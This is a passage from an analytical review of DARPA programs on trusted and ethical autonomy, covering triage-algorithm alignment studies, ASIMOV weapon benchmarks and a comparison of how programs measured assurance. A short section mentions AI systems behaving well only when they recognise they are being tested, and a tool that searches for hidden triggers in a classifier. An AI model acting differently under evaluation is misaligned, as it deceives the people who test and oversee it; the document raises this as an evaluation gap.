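SoarTech's team used a more elaborate score in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025). They describe a person by a probability distribution, which records where the person's choices center and how much they vary. They compare two distributions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two and measures how far each lies from that average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On affiliation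 alone, the divergence from the medic is about 0.01 for Algorithm A and 0.30 for Algorithm B.

When the team used a single number as the target, alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for software built to match the target perfectly. The scores spread out when the team used distributions instead.

### Early experiments

In SoarTech's first structured test of the theory, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes studied. The attributes were a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life. Thirty-two military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics judged decisions by software tuned to different profiles. Cohn and colleagues thought they had used too few probes, about 12 per attribute, and that the scenarios were unclear.

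For the next study, the team added an estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were and showed participants the options the software had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. The team then developed a new way to score the attributes, based on a larger group's answers, and when they applied it to the same data, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

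The explanation is plausible, since a poorly measured attribute rarely predicts anything. But researchers who rescore their data after a disappointing result are more likely to find an effect that isn't there. A study with new participants and different attributes is a better test.

### The evaluation with 64 military medical personnel

CACI's evaluation had both. For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics. They report results for 64 of the 75.

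Researchers first profiled each participant from their answers to a set of probes, then picked the target profiles that matched the participant most and least closely. Participants read the decisions of an aligned system, a misaligned one and the baseline, rated how much they trusted each, and chose which decision-maker they would rather delegate to. Under DARPA's original plan, participants would not know whether a human or an algorithm had made the decisions, so that their opinion of AI would not affect the result.

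| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alignment on one attribute and trust | r = 0.22 (63 people, 189 ratings) |
| Alignment on several attributes and trust | r = 0.23 (64 people, 256 ratings) |
| Alignment and choosing the aligned system | Odds ratio 2.75 |
| Forced choices won by the aligned system over the baseline | 85% |

All three statistical relationships were significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, and 0.23² is about 0.05. The other 95 percent of the variation in trust was related to something else, such as how generously people rate things in general.

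Another way to picture it is to ask how often a system with above-average alignment would also get above-average trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, the answer is

*½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π*

which comes to about 57 percent for these correlations, compared with 50 percent for no relationship at all. The researchers had also deliberately chosen very close and very distant matches. Among systems that differed less, the correlation would probably be weaker.

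The odds ratio means that each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 73 percent. McVay and colleagues do not define the unit. If one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1, a more realistic improvement of 0.1 would raise a 50 percent chance only to about 52.5 percent.

The 85 percent figure can coexist with such small correlations. For example, a generous medic might rate the aligned system 9 out of 10 and the baseline 8, while a harsh medic rates them 3 and 2. Both would choose the aligned system, yet the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only 0.16, because the two medics differ by 6 points on each system, while each medic's ratings of the two systems differ by only 1. The forced choice is the more informative measure for predicting which of two systems a medic will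 pick.

DARPA's preliminary goal for that choice was a 60 percent preference over the baseline in the first phase and 85 percent in the second, although another passage of the solicitation gives the second figure as 80 percent. The result meets the goal either way. DARPA also wanted the alignment score to agree with people's trust ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 later. The score was a poor guide to how much people trusted any given system. If DARPA kept this goal, the score probably missed even the first-phase figure, because an intraclass correlation is usually no higher than an ordinary one.

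### Virtual reality and the British trials

A medic may behave differently among screaming casualties than when answering a questionnaire, so DARPA wanted virtual-reality tests that reproduce some of the pressure. McVay and colleagues placed participants in an open-ended simulation and checked whether their answers to the probes predicted their behavior in it. They report effects on the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties, how close they stayed and how they responded to a threat.

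This is useful evidence that the probes measure a real tendency and not just a way of answering questions. But McVay and colleagues do not give the sizes of these effects, so the probes may predict behavior well or only slightly better than chance. The validation also concerns the people's own behavior and doesn't test whether they would delegate more readily under pressure.

British researchers ran related trials at two military sites in October 2025, using ITM's equipment and methods. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from the UK defense ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), participants completed desktop scenarios and then virtual reality ones. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterward that the "medic" was an AI. The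 announcement gives no results.

### From "would delegate" to "should delegate"

Suppose further trials confirm that medics prefer a system that decides as they do. To conclude that they should delegate to it, one would also have to accept four premises:

- Medics who prefer the system in an experiment would hand it real decisions.
- The system is competent as well as aligned.
- The medic's priorities are acceptable ones.
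- The medic is the right person for the system to match.

The forced choice had no "neither" option, so a medic who considered both systems dangerous still had to pick one, and could pick the aligned system every time without wanting to use it. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes DARPA's 85 percent goal as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which is a much stronger claim than medics preferring the aligned system to a baseline.

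People's reported trust in an AI can differ greatly from their willingness to delegate to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people could delegate to an AI, check its work or reject its help. They delegated fully in only 12 percent of 392 trials, and they kept control in 79 percent of the trials in which they reported high trust. The tasks were not triage, and a medic with no time to check might delegate more often. But the result shows why an experiment on delegation needs to let people refuse.

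DARPA focused on human attributes instead of error rates, and it gave the algorithms a computer-readable description of each scene so that perception errors would not affect the results. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of shared values, but it means a system could do well in the evaluation and still misjudge how much blood a real patient has lost.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats rational delegation as a balance between an agent's values, its accuracy and the actions available to it. On this account, delegating every kind of problem requires almost perfect alignment, but delegating a single kind of problem can be sensible despite considerable misalignment if the agent is accurate enough. For example, a medic might reasonably prefer a system whose priorities differ slightly from their own if it is much better at spotting internal bleeding.

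When a task has right answers, people consider accuracy in deciding whether to delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to delegate to an AI the more strongly they believed it would be correct. They updated their beliefs in the right direction as evidence came in, but only about half as much as they should have under probability theory. Triage medics would learn even less from experience, because nobody can tell them afterward whether the AI was right about the hardest decisions.

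The most serious objection is that people may prefer a system because it shares their biases. In the worked example, the medic favors the home unit in seven cases out of ten, Algorithm A in eight, and Algorithm B in one. Algorithm A has the better alignment score, although many people would think B fairer on this point.

An experiment within the program suggests that agreement can raise trust even when it is weak evidence that the AI's decisions are good. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed an AI's triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training, who had little reason to think their own choices were good. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had the most effect when the participant and the AI already agreed, so Smith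 and colleagues concluded that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it. If so, explanations would do little to correct a bias that the person and the AI share.

A defender of the program can answer that "bias" is the wrong word when there is no right answer. This argument is convincing for some attributes. Sensible medics can disagree about whether to stay with one patient or search for others, so matching the medic in charge is as reasonable as any other policy. The same may be true of choosing by affiliation when two patients' injuries are equally bad, which is how Dstl describes the choice.

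The defense is much weaker when the injuries differ. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which describes Kitware's software, a thief is more badly injured than the person who tried to stop the theft. The steered system treats the thief second because the other person has more "moral merit". The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. A medic who treats a comrade before a more urgently wounded enemy breaks this rule, and software that copies the medic breaks it faster and more consistently. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which reuses six triage attributes from the early research, even calls the profiles "target biases".

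Published averages cannot show how often this happened in the evaluation. The aligned system may be the one that treats by urgency alone for a medic with a low merit focus, while for a medic with a high merit focus it could be the one that makes a badly hurt attacker wait. Separate results for the two groups would show whether medics preferred sound judgment or just judgment similar to their own.

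In DARPA's hospital example, the surgeon in charge is an obvious person for the software to match. The choice is harder in the small unit, where the soldiers lack medical experience, so the software is supposed to imitate experts instead. If people trust systems that resemble themselves, these soldiers may distrust the system they ought to use. Patients also have a stake in the decision, and McVay and colleagues suggest a future version that would act as a patient's advocate.

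### The program's safeguards

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) described the alignment score as a method for establishing "appropriate trust", so the program was not simply trying to make people delegate more. ITM's main protection against copying bad judgment is its choice of whom to copy. DARPA wanted reference pools of people the military already trusts with critical decisions. This excludes incompetent and reckless people, but a respected surgeon can still favor casualties from their own unit.

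DARPA also told the policy and ethics team to draft a certification model to help decide who would benefit from a triage algorithm and when adopting one is appropriate. The team had to recommend a way to measure each requirement, such as performance. This implies that a medic's preference for an algorithm is not enough to justify adopting it. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast with the program's researchers and ethics advisers, similarly describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The advisers' written recommendations do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which attributes the advisers would allow a system to copy.

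Cohn and colleagues, who built one of the alignment scores, warn that personalization can amplify individual biases. For example, software matched to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life could give low priority to severely disabled patients. They also worry about who is accountable if care departs from the usual standard because the software follows one person's style. They propose letting personal profiles operate only within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics.

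This is probably the right solution, but someone has to write those limits down, and a written limit creates right and wrong answers that testers can check. The program now has a chance to do this in cybersecurity. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to that field, where a system must weigh secrecy, data integrity and keeping services running.

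Testers could check for shared bias by including decisions that match a medic's profile but break a rule. Suppose a medic reviews 40 decision records that closely match the medic's own priorities, and chooses after each one whether to delegate. Twenty of the records follow triage rules and 20 break them. If the medic delegates after 18 of the records that follow the rules and 3 of those that break them, willingness to delegate is a useful signal. If the medic instead delegates after 17 of the records that break the rules, the medic is responding to the resemblance and overlooking the broken rules.

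## Ethical readiness of autonomous weapons

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) starts from limits written into law and doctrine. Its contractors compare autonomous weapons with the laws of war, a mission's rules of engagement and the commander's intent, whereas the In the Moment program compared software with individual people. ASIMOV's contractors build benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring system, and do not build weapons.

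DARPA invited proposals in January 2024. That December, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

### Difficulty and readiness

Each benchmark must measure both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a weapon is to handle it. Measuring difficulty is necessary because avoiding ethical violations in an empty desert is little evidence of how a weapon would behave in a town.

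DARPA modeled its proposed "autonomy readiness levels" on "technology readiness levels", a scale from the 1970s for rating how mature a technology is. It wanted a weapon to be rated separately on each ethical principle, so that it might reach level 5 on one and level 8 on another. Sheridan and Verplank's levels, by contrast, describe how a person and a machine divide the work. DARPA let each team decide how many readiness levels to use and what each one meant.

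It chose autonomous weapons because it considered them the hardest case. A benchmark that worked for them could later be adapted to easier ones.

### From a principle to something a tester can observe

The principles are the Pentagon's five for AI, which an advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, recommended in 2019. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, give them in full. In short, they are:

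| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
| Equitable | The organization takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in them |
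| Governable | The AI does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people or software can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves |

DARPA asked teams to break each principle into attributes, each attribute into behaviors, and each behavior into "observables" that a tester can record. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues from Lockheed Martin's team, describes a drone scenario that can illustrate the process. The drone is allowed to attack enemy vehicles inside a set zone. It finds a convoy there, but there is a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south.

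| Step | "Governable" for this drone |
|---|---|
| Attribute | It fulfills its intended function |
| Behavior | It detects and avoids unintended consequences |
| Observable | Whether it predicts damage to the hospital and breaks off the attack |
| Pass mark (invented) | It breaks off in 95 of 100 simulated runs in which the blast would reach the hospital |

The attribute and the behavior are DARPA's examples, and the observable combines two items from its list. A tester can score this observable, but it describes a weapon that stops itself, whereas the principle covers a person switching off a weapon that misbehaves. DARPA's example table also put shutdown under "reliable" instead of "governable".

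This gap is hard to close in simulation. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot show how reliable a physical kill switch is. It also cannot show whether anyone would use the switch in time unless a real operator takes part. A weapon could therefore score high on governability without any test of whether a person can control it.

Several of the other principles have a related problem because they place duties on organizations. A simulated flight cannot show, for example, whether developers took steps to reduce bias. DARPA asked for observables from a weapon's whole life, including its development and training. Arkin and colleagues plan to score design and testing records separately from the weapon's behavior.

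### Test ports

An autonomous weapon can make the right decision for the wrong reason. Suppose a drone does not fire on a convoy near a hospital. It may have calculated that the blast would reach the hospital, or it may have failed to detect the convoy in fog. An evaluator who sees only the decision would score both cases the same, although in the second the drone might well fire on a clear day.

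DARPA's remedy was the "test port", a point at which testers can read information inside the system before it reaches a final decision. The solicitation lists three kinds of information that a benchmark might need:

- what the weapon has detected and identified
- what it has taken into account about the surroundings, such as no-strike lists and nearby people
- how it has reasoned about the attack, including the expected damage and the alternatives

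With this access, a tester can find the step that went wrong. DARPA hoped testers might one day count ethical true and false positives, much as they do for a classifier.

Diller and colleagues built a related check into their benchmark. They can replace the drone's camera-based detection with perfect information from the simulator. If the drone still makes the same mistake, the fault is in its reasoning rather than its detection. Fremont's team used the same method when they gave the taxiing aircraft its true position.

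Test ports require access that a manufacturer may not want to give. DARPA limited early testing to open-source or otherwise fully inspectable software, and warned that future systems might have to be at least partly open to inspection. Learned components also make this testing difficult, because a network that maps images directly to actions may have no internal step that corresponds to "expected damage".

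Even when such a number exists, it may have little influence on the decision. Testers could check by changing it. If they raise the expected damage tenfold and the drone still attacks, the drone isn't using the number shown at the port.

### Coverage, repeatability and compactness

DARPA set three program metrics for the benchmarks themselves. The arithmetic below is from the solicitation.

| Metric | What it measures | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
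|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of similar scenarios that get the same score | 30 of 50 = 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs while keeping the benchmark effective | 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 | None | Undecided |

These are sensible engineering goals. Testers can't use a benchmark that fails on a fifth of their scenarios or gives a different result whenever the light changes, and a benchmark that needs 100 inputs may be too expensive to run.

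The definitions are loose, however. DARPA counts a scenario as covered if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", which are very different standards. For repeatability, DARPA counts identical scores in its worked example but correct scores in its table of targets.

Compactness has a similar problem. The smaller benchmark must keep 90 percent of the coverage from phase 1. If phase 1 coverage was 80 percent, the smaller benchmark needs to cover only 72 percent (0.9 × 80), although the coverage target for phase 2 is 95 percent. DARPA planned to refine the definition with its ethics advisers and military operators.

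### Passing all three and measuring the wrong thing

A benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 in every scenario would be useless, yet its coverage would be 100 percent on the looser definition, because it would never produce an error. Its repeatability would also be 100 percent, because its scores would never change. No benchmark could be more compact, because it would need no inputs.

A team might submit a benchmark that mostly measures how well a weapon recognizes vehicles. Such a benchmark could handle nearly every scenario, give consistent scores and use few inputs. But it would give a high score to a drone that correctly identified a convoy and then destroyed it along with a hospital.

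A fault can even make a benchmark look more repeatable. The score should stay the same if testers change the time of day by ten minutes, but it may need to change a great deal if they move the convoy 50 meters closer to the hospital, though both variations are small. A benchmark that ignored the hospital would therefore look more repeatable than one that took it into account.

Making a benchmark compact encourages teams to drop rare cases. Suppose a benchmark covers 800 of 1,000 scenarios in phase 1, and 60 of those 800 involve soldiers who are surrendering. The compact version has to cover only 720, so the team could remove every input needed to recognize a surrender and still meet the requirement. Attacking people who have surrendered is a war crime, even if the situation is rare.

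Requiring correct scores would prevent much of this, but someone would have to know them. The correct score is easy to determine for a plainly unlawful attack, but experienced officers and lawyers may disagree on the score for a lawful attack that would kill some civilians. This difficulty led In the Moment to measure agreement with individuals instead.

### What the advisers and the test team could do

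ASIMOV has two groups that could catch such errors. The government test team, drawn from DARPA, the armed services and the Pentagon's testing and simulation staff, runs the evaluations. It can decide whether a benchmark's coverage is acceptable and can supply its own scenarios and algorithms. The second group advises on ethical, legal and social implications. It comments on how teams break down the principles, and reviews the scenarios and results "from a human vantage point".

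The test team's most useful step could be to submit weapons with known faults. For example, it could copy a targeting algorithm, change the copy to ignore the no-strike list, and run both versions through the benchmark. If they receive similar scores, the benchmark has failed, regardless of its coverage. This check requires agreement only on which version is worse, not on the right score for either.

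The advisers could write pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail and say in advance whether that detail should change the score. They could also score some simulated attacks without seeing the benchmark's results. The benchmark's scores should match theirs when they agree with one another. If they split evenly, the benchmark should probably label the case as disputed instead of assigning a level.

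The advisers give input, which DARPA reviews, but the solicitation does not require DARPA to follow it. The three metrics, however, help decide whether a team keeps its funding, so a team with a month left before an evaluation will probably spend it working on coverage.

By contrast, an earlier DARPA program, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), brought in legal and ethical experts while engineers were still designing the system. Kitware (2024), which worked on both programs, describes URSA as a study of how ethical considerations affect the development of advanced autonomous systems.

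Advisers can change what engineers build during the design stage, for instance by persuading them to add a step in which a person confirms a target. ASIMOV's benchmarks come later and can only measure what was built. But other people can check benchmark results and compare them across weapons, which they cannot do with advice given in a design meeting. The two methods would work well together, since advisers who helped design a weapon would know which of its weaknesses a benchmark should test.

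Some critics would object even to a perfect benchmark. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that people should ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons legally compliant. No one can answer that question from a single weapon's score, and a high score could even make commanders more willing to use force. Within the program, only ASIMOV's advisers have a role that extends to such questions, because DARPA asked them for views from outside military values.

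### Kitware's benchmark

Diller and colleagues give the fullest published account of a benchmark. They divided the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables. Their paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but its contributors and terms match those of Kitware's $3.9 million ASIMOV contract.

Each observable has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100, and the weapon either passes or fails it. An attribute's score is the lowest difficulty among the observables the weapon passed. A separate "confidence" figure is the share of observables it passed. The paper's example is an attribute with three observables, of difficulty 30, 50 and 80. The last row of the table below applies the same rule to another case.

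| Result of a run | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| It fails the easiest one | 50 | 67% |
| It passes only the hardest one | 80 | 33% |

The score rises as the weapon fails more. Diller and colleagues accept this because they wanted to track successes and failures separately, and a reader who looks at both columns won't be misled. But people tend to quote a readiness level by itself, and a buyer who compared the three weapons by score alone would choose the worst one.

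The measure of difficulty is also questionable. In the example for spotting vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, which all affect how well the drone can see. The easiest of the four conditions sets the value, so a flight at midday in the thickest fog has a difficulty of only 10. This rule is cautious, since it stops a weapon from getting too much credit for a test that was easy in one respect. But the four conditions don't make the decision to attack any harder ethically, and the example leaves out factors that would, such as enemy deception or a late change to the rules of engagement.

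The method reasonably tests whether a weapon can tell civilians from soldiers, because a weapon that can't do this can't behave ethically. The simulated trials also varied how many civilians were present and how close they were.

Those trials covered 215 configurations and five of the 43 attributes. The drone had to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. It recognized objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios. Diller and colleagues concluded that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

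That verdict is clear and useful, and a single score for mission success would have hidden it. The work is only a first demonstration, because the team wrote the drone's simple search software itself and tested no other system. A harder test would be to find a fault in a weapon whose makers believed it was safe.

### Legal floors and weighted averages

Arkin and colleagues combine their measurements into a scale that starts with the law. Level 0 means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, and level 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately keeping civilian harm below the legal limit.

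The main advantage of this scheme is its minimum standard, under which honorable or accurate conduct elsewhere can't make up for an illegal attack. The higher levels are less clear, because an attack is either lawful or not, and the paper doesn't explain what a 20 percent improvement would be. It describes a method but reports no test results.

A weighted average sets no minimum for any individual score, so high scores can offset a very low one. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how a computer could choose the weights for such an average. They work at the University of New South Wales and acknowledge Pentagon funding, but don't name ASIMOV. They assume that good ethical metrics already exist, though designing them is most of what ASIMOV set out to do.

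Their example compares two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, which here stands for how acceptable an attack would be ethically. The second scores 8 and 10. If *w* is the weight on protecting forces, the first scenario ranks higher when

*15w + 4(1 − w) > 8w + 10(1 − w)*

which simplifies to *w* > 6 ÷ 13, or about 0.46. Three ways of calculating the weight gave 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07, so two methods favored using the weapon in the first scenario and one favored the second. Nothing about the weapon or the scenarios had changed.

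The methods weight each measure by how much it varies in simulation. Akay and colleagues reason that a measure that hardly varies carries little information, so if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less. This makes sense for choosing among the available options, but it is a poor way to judge whether any of them is acceptable, because the commander may need to reject them all.

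The method that gave 0.07 used an expert's expectations, but it put most of the weight on proportionality because the simulation differed from those expectations, not because the expert had called proportionality more important. In Akay and colleagues' approach, a commander approves the measures before the simulation and chooses among the final options afterward. During the simulation, however, the computer makes the trade-offs, and the commander may see only the options that remain.

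### The program after the change in Pentagon policy

The remaining teams have mostly published descriptions of their plans. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) reports that CoVar won an $8 million contract. CoVar (2024) said it would derive "ethical challenge ratings" for scenarios. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* describes a joint project between Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales to evaluate particular weapons instead of debating autonomous weapons in general.

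The government team's scores do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any benchmark reached 80 percent coverage. In its solicitation, DARPA said it expected contractors to need permission to publish, but in December 2024 it said that the work would be public and that it intended to make the tools available to everyone.

Pentagon policy changed while the teams were working. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum to its senior leaders. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as being among the "blockers" to remove. One heading in the memorandum reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

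ASIMOV is based on the five principles and a 2022 plan for putting responsible AI into practice, so the new policy weakens the case for it inside the Pentagon. Officials who care only about lawful use would still need to know whether a weapon can comply with the law, which Arkin and colleagues' numbered levels are meant to measure, but they would have less reason to pay for the letters. The directive on autonomous weapons also remained in force in July 2026.

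DARPA does not appear to have announced the start of the second phase or the cancellation of the program. The *ASIMOV* program page still describes the work in the present tense, without giving its status. The program was due to last 24 months, and CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so the original schedule would have ended around late 2026. Kitware's team published its benchmark in May 2026, four months after the new strategy, so the policy did not stop all publication.

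The proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational test office would also affect ASIMOV, because DARPA designed the benchmarks for military testers. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) requests $112.4 million for the operational testing account, down from $336.1 million the year before. With a third of the money, testers would have to choose carefully which new benchmarks to adopt, and Diller and colleagues warn that their benchmark takes a lot of expert labor to develop and update.

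## Independent evaluation and the choice of measures

ASIMOV's benchmarks, like DARPA's other measures of control and assurance, will have little value unless someone outside DARPA uses them. Anyone who does will be working with a mixed set of measures, because the programs differed widely in what they observed and who judged the results.

### The programs compared

The table describes seven DARPA programs using the five parts of a test specification. Where targets rose from phase to phase, it gives the last one DARPA published.

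| Program | Property claimed | What testers observe | Pass mark | Conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (2012) | Outsiders cannot take control of the vehicle | Whether hackers take control | No takeovers | Six weeks of attacks with inside access | A hired red team |
| XAI (2016) | Explanations help people understand and manage a system | Ratings, predictions of the system's behavior, task performance | No fixed number | Mostly short tasks that people did alone | Mainly the research teams, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator |
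| Assured Autonomy (2017) | Evidence of safety can cover vehicles with learned components | Size of the system analyzed, load from monitors, pieces of evidence, number of trials | For example, monitors add at most 10% to the computing load | Simulators and stand-in vehicles | DARPA, on problems from separate companies |
| ACE (2019) | Pilots' trust matches what the AI can do | Disengagements, cross-checks, workload, trust ratings | None made public | Simulators and live flights | The research teams |
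| In the Moment (2022) | People delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they do | Which of two systems a medic prefers | 85% choose the aligned system | Written triage scenarios | CACI |
| ANSR (2022) | Performance holds up when the surroundings change | The drop in performance | Below 5% | Evaluators alter the scene | A red team |
| ASIMOV (2024) | A benchmark can measure ethical difficulty and readiness | Coverage and repeatability | 95% for each | Simulated scenarios | Government testers |

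A single break-in would have refuted the HACMS claim. Few of the other rows pair a claim with an observation that tests it so directly. Assured Autonomy's targets, for instance, mostly describe the engineers' tools.

Programs generally used more independent evaluators when they tested machines than when they studied people. Hackers attacked the HACMS vehicles, and government staff score ASIMOV's benchmarks. But XAI teams mostly ran their own user studies, and ACE's published trust results come from the researchers who developed the measures. One likely reason is that an evaluator can run someone else's software overnight, while a study of operators takes months of recruiting and training. A program can still arrange an independent study of people, as In the Moment did when CACI tested medics' preferences with algorithms that other companies had built.

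### Patterns and exceptions

Two lines of research seem to have run side by side, one among engineers who verify software and the other among psychologists who study operators. The Air Force's control levels rated aircraft, XAI tested users, and ACE compared pilots' trust with the AI's ability. But programs did not move in order from measuring the machine to measuring the person and then the two together. Sheridan and Verplank were already describing how a person and a computer divide a decision in 1978, and DARPA returned to measuring the machine with Assured Autonomy, ANSR and ASIMOV.

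A 1994 study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggests why it matters that the two lines of research seldom met. MacKenzie estimated that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide by the end of 1992. He attributed more than 90 percent of the deaths to faulty interaction between people and computers, and about 3 percent to software errors. Of the roughly 30 deaths in the software category, 28 occurred in a single incident in 1991, when a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud. The count is old, and MacKenzie stressed that it was very uncertain. Investigators who can't find a bug may also blame the operator by default. But even if the true share of software errors were several times higher, a program that verified only the software would not address the cause of most of these deaths.

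Most of the programs' main measures also improve when people use the machine more. A robot scores better when nobody intervenes, DARPA wanted ACE to increase trust, and In the Moment's forced choice did not let medics refuse both systems.

The experiments were often more balanced than the headlines. Wright and colleagues counted how many of RoboLeader's wrong recommendations people rejected, and Auto GCAS's developers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash. Researchers therefore knew how to measure people's refusal to follow a system, but program goals seldom required them to do so.

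Testers nearly always treated the adversary as external to the system. The HACMS red team acted as hackers, and ANSR's evaluators change the scene around a drone. Two cases come close to being exceptions, because the HACMS red team had access to the vehicle's own computers and the Carnegie Mellon tool in XAI searched for triggers hidden inside a classifier. In both, however, the adversary was still a person who had tampered with the machine.

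None of the seven programs' published measures covers a system that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested. That omission was reasonable for flight controllers and image classifiers, but it is a bigger gap for AIQ, the DARPA program that tries to predict the test results of generative models. If a model behaved differently under test, a prediction could match its score and still be wrong about its behavior in use.

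Finally, few of these programs could have shown that their own premise was wrong, although most could show that a team had failed. ASIMOV's manager admitted that the goal might be impossible, but the program's solicitation doesn't describe a result that would show this. XAI's teams found that explanations helped only on some tasks, yet the synopsis published after the program ended repeated the premise that machines need to explain themselves. In the Moment came closer to testing its theory, because a preference near 50 percent would have been strong evidence against it. But SoarTech's researchers revised the scenarios and the scoring after a disappointing first test, and a stopping rule written in advance would have made the later success more convincing.

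### Short terms, funding and the handover to a service

These choices make sense for a program manager who stays three to five years and cannot wait for rare failures. If a vehicle fails on average once in 1,000 missions, a program that runs 200 missions has an 82 percent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of having no failures. Measuring computing load, coverage and questionnaire scores produces usable numbers within a single phase.

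Metrics also help decide whether a team keeps its funding. This protects the government from teams that deliver much less than they promise, but it gives a team that discovers a flaw in the metric no reason to report it just before an evaluation. A manager who raises the standard midway through a program may have no passing teams to show superiors. Assured Autonomy awarded separate contracts for test problems, but this addressed these incentives only partly because teams could still propose their own metrics.

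The last incentive comes from outside the program. DARPA does not field weapons, so a successful project needs a military service to pay to finish it. A finding that one soldier can run four robots, for example, would appeal to a service that is short of people. It would be at least as useful to learn that one soldier watching four robots misses a third of their errors, but the service would then need to buy fewer robots per soldier or hire more soldiers.

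Auto GCAS is the best counterexample, because the Air Force adopted a system whose main purpose is safety. Its developers had two advantages. The buyer was the Air Force, which would lose its own pilots and jets if the system failed. The developers also had nearly three decades between the early automatic version and service on the F-16, which is about seven terms for a typical DARPA program manager.

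### MacKenzie on proof and certainty

MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, examines disputes over American test flights. The Air Force fired missiles from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union, a route nobody could test. The claim that the missiles were accurate therefore depended on a judgment that the two flights were similar enough, and critics and guidance engineers disagreed about whether they were.

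Every "conditions" entry in the table depends on the same judgment about whether the test resembles real use closely enough. A medic answering written scenarios partly resembles a medic under fire, as a quiet afternoon in a simulator partly resembles a long patrol. More trials cannot settle whether that is enough. Someone has to argue that it is, and the people who ran the test are rarely the best judges of that argument.

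MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough", a rough account of who doubts a technology. The engineers who produce the test data know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain. People who oppose the program or back a rival technology are uncertain too. Uncertainty is lowest between these two groups, among managers and users who are committed to the program but did not produce the evidence.

The Patriot case fits well, since the Army was confident in the system and Hawley's 1992 warning made little impression. Auto GCAS fits less well, because test pilots were users and still worried a great deal about false recoveries, probably because they would have been in the cockpit when one happened. Officials who approve weapons from an office are more likely to fall into the certainty trough. If they receive a readiness level without the testers' list of untried conditions, they don't see the doubts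 that insiders hold.

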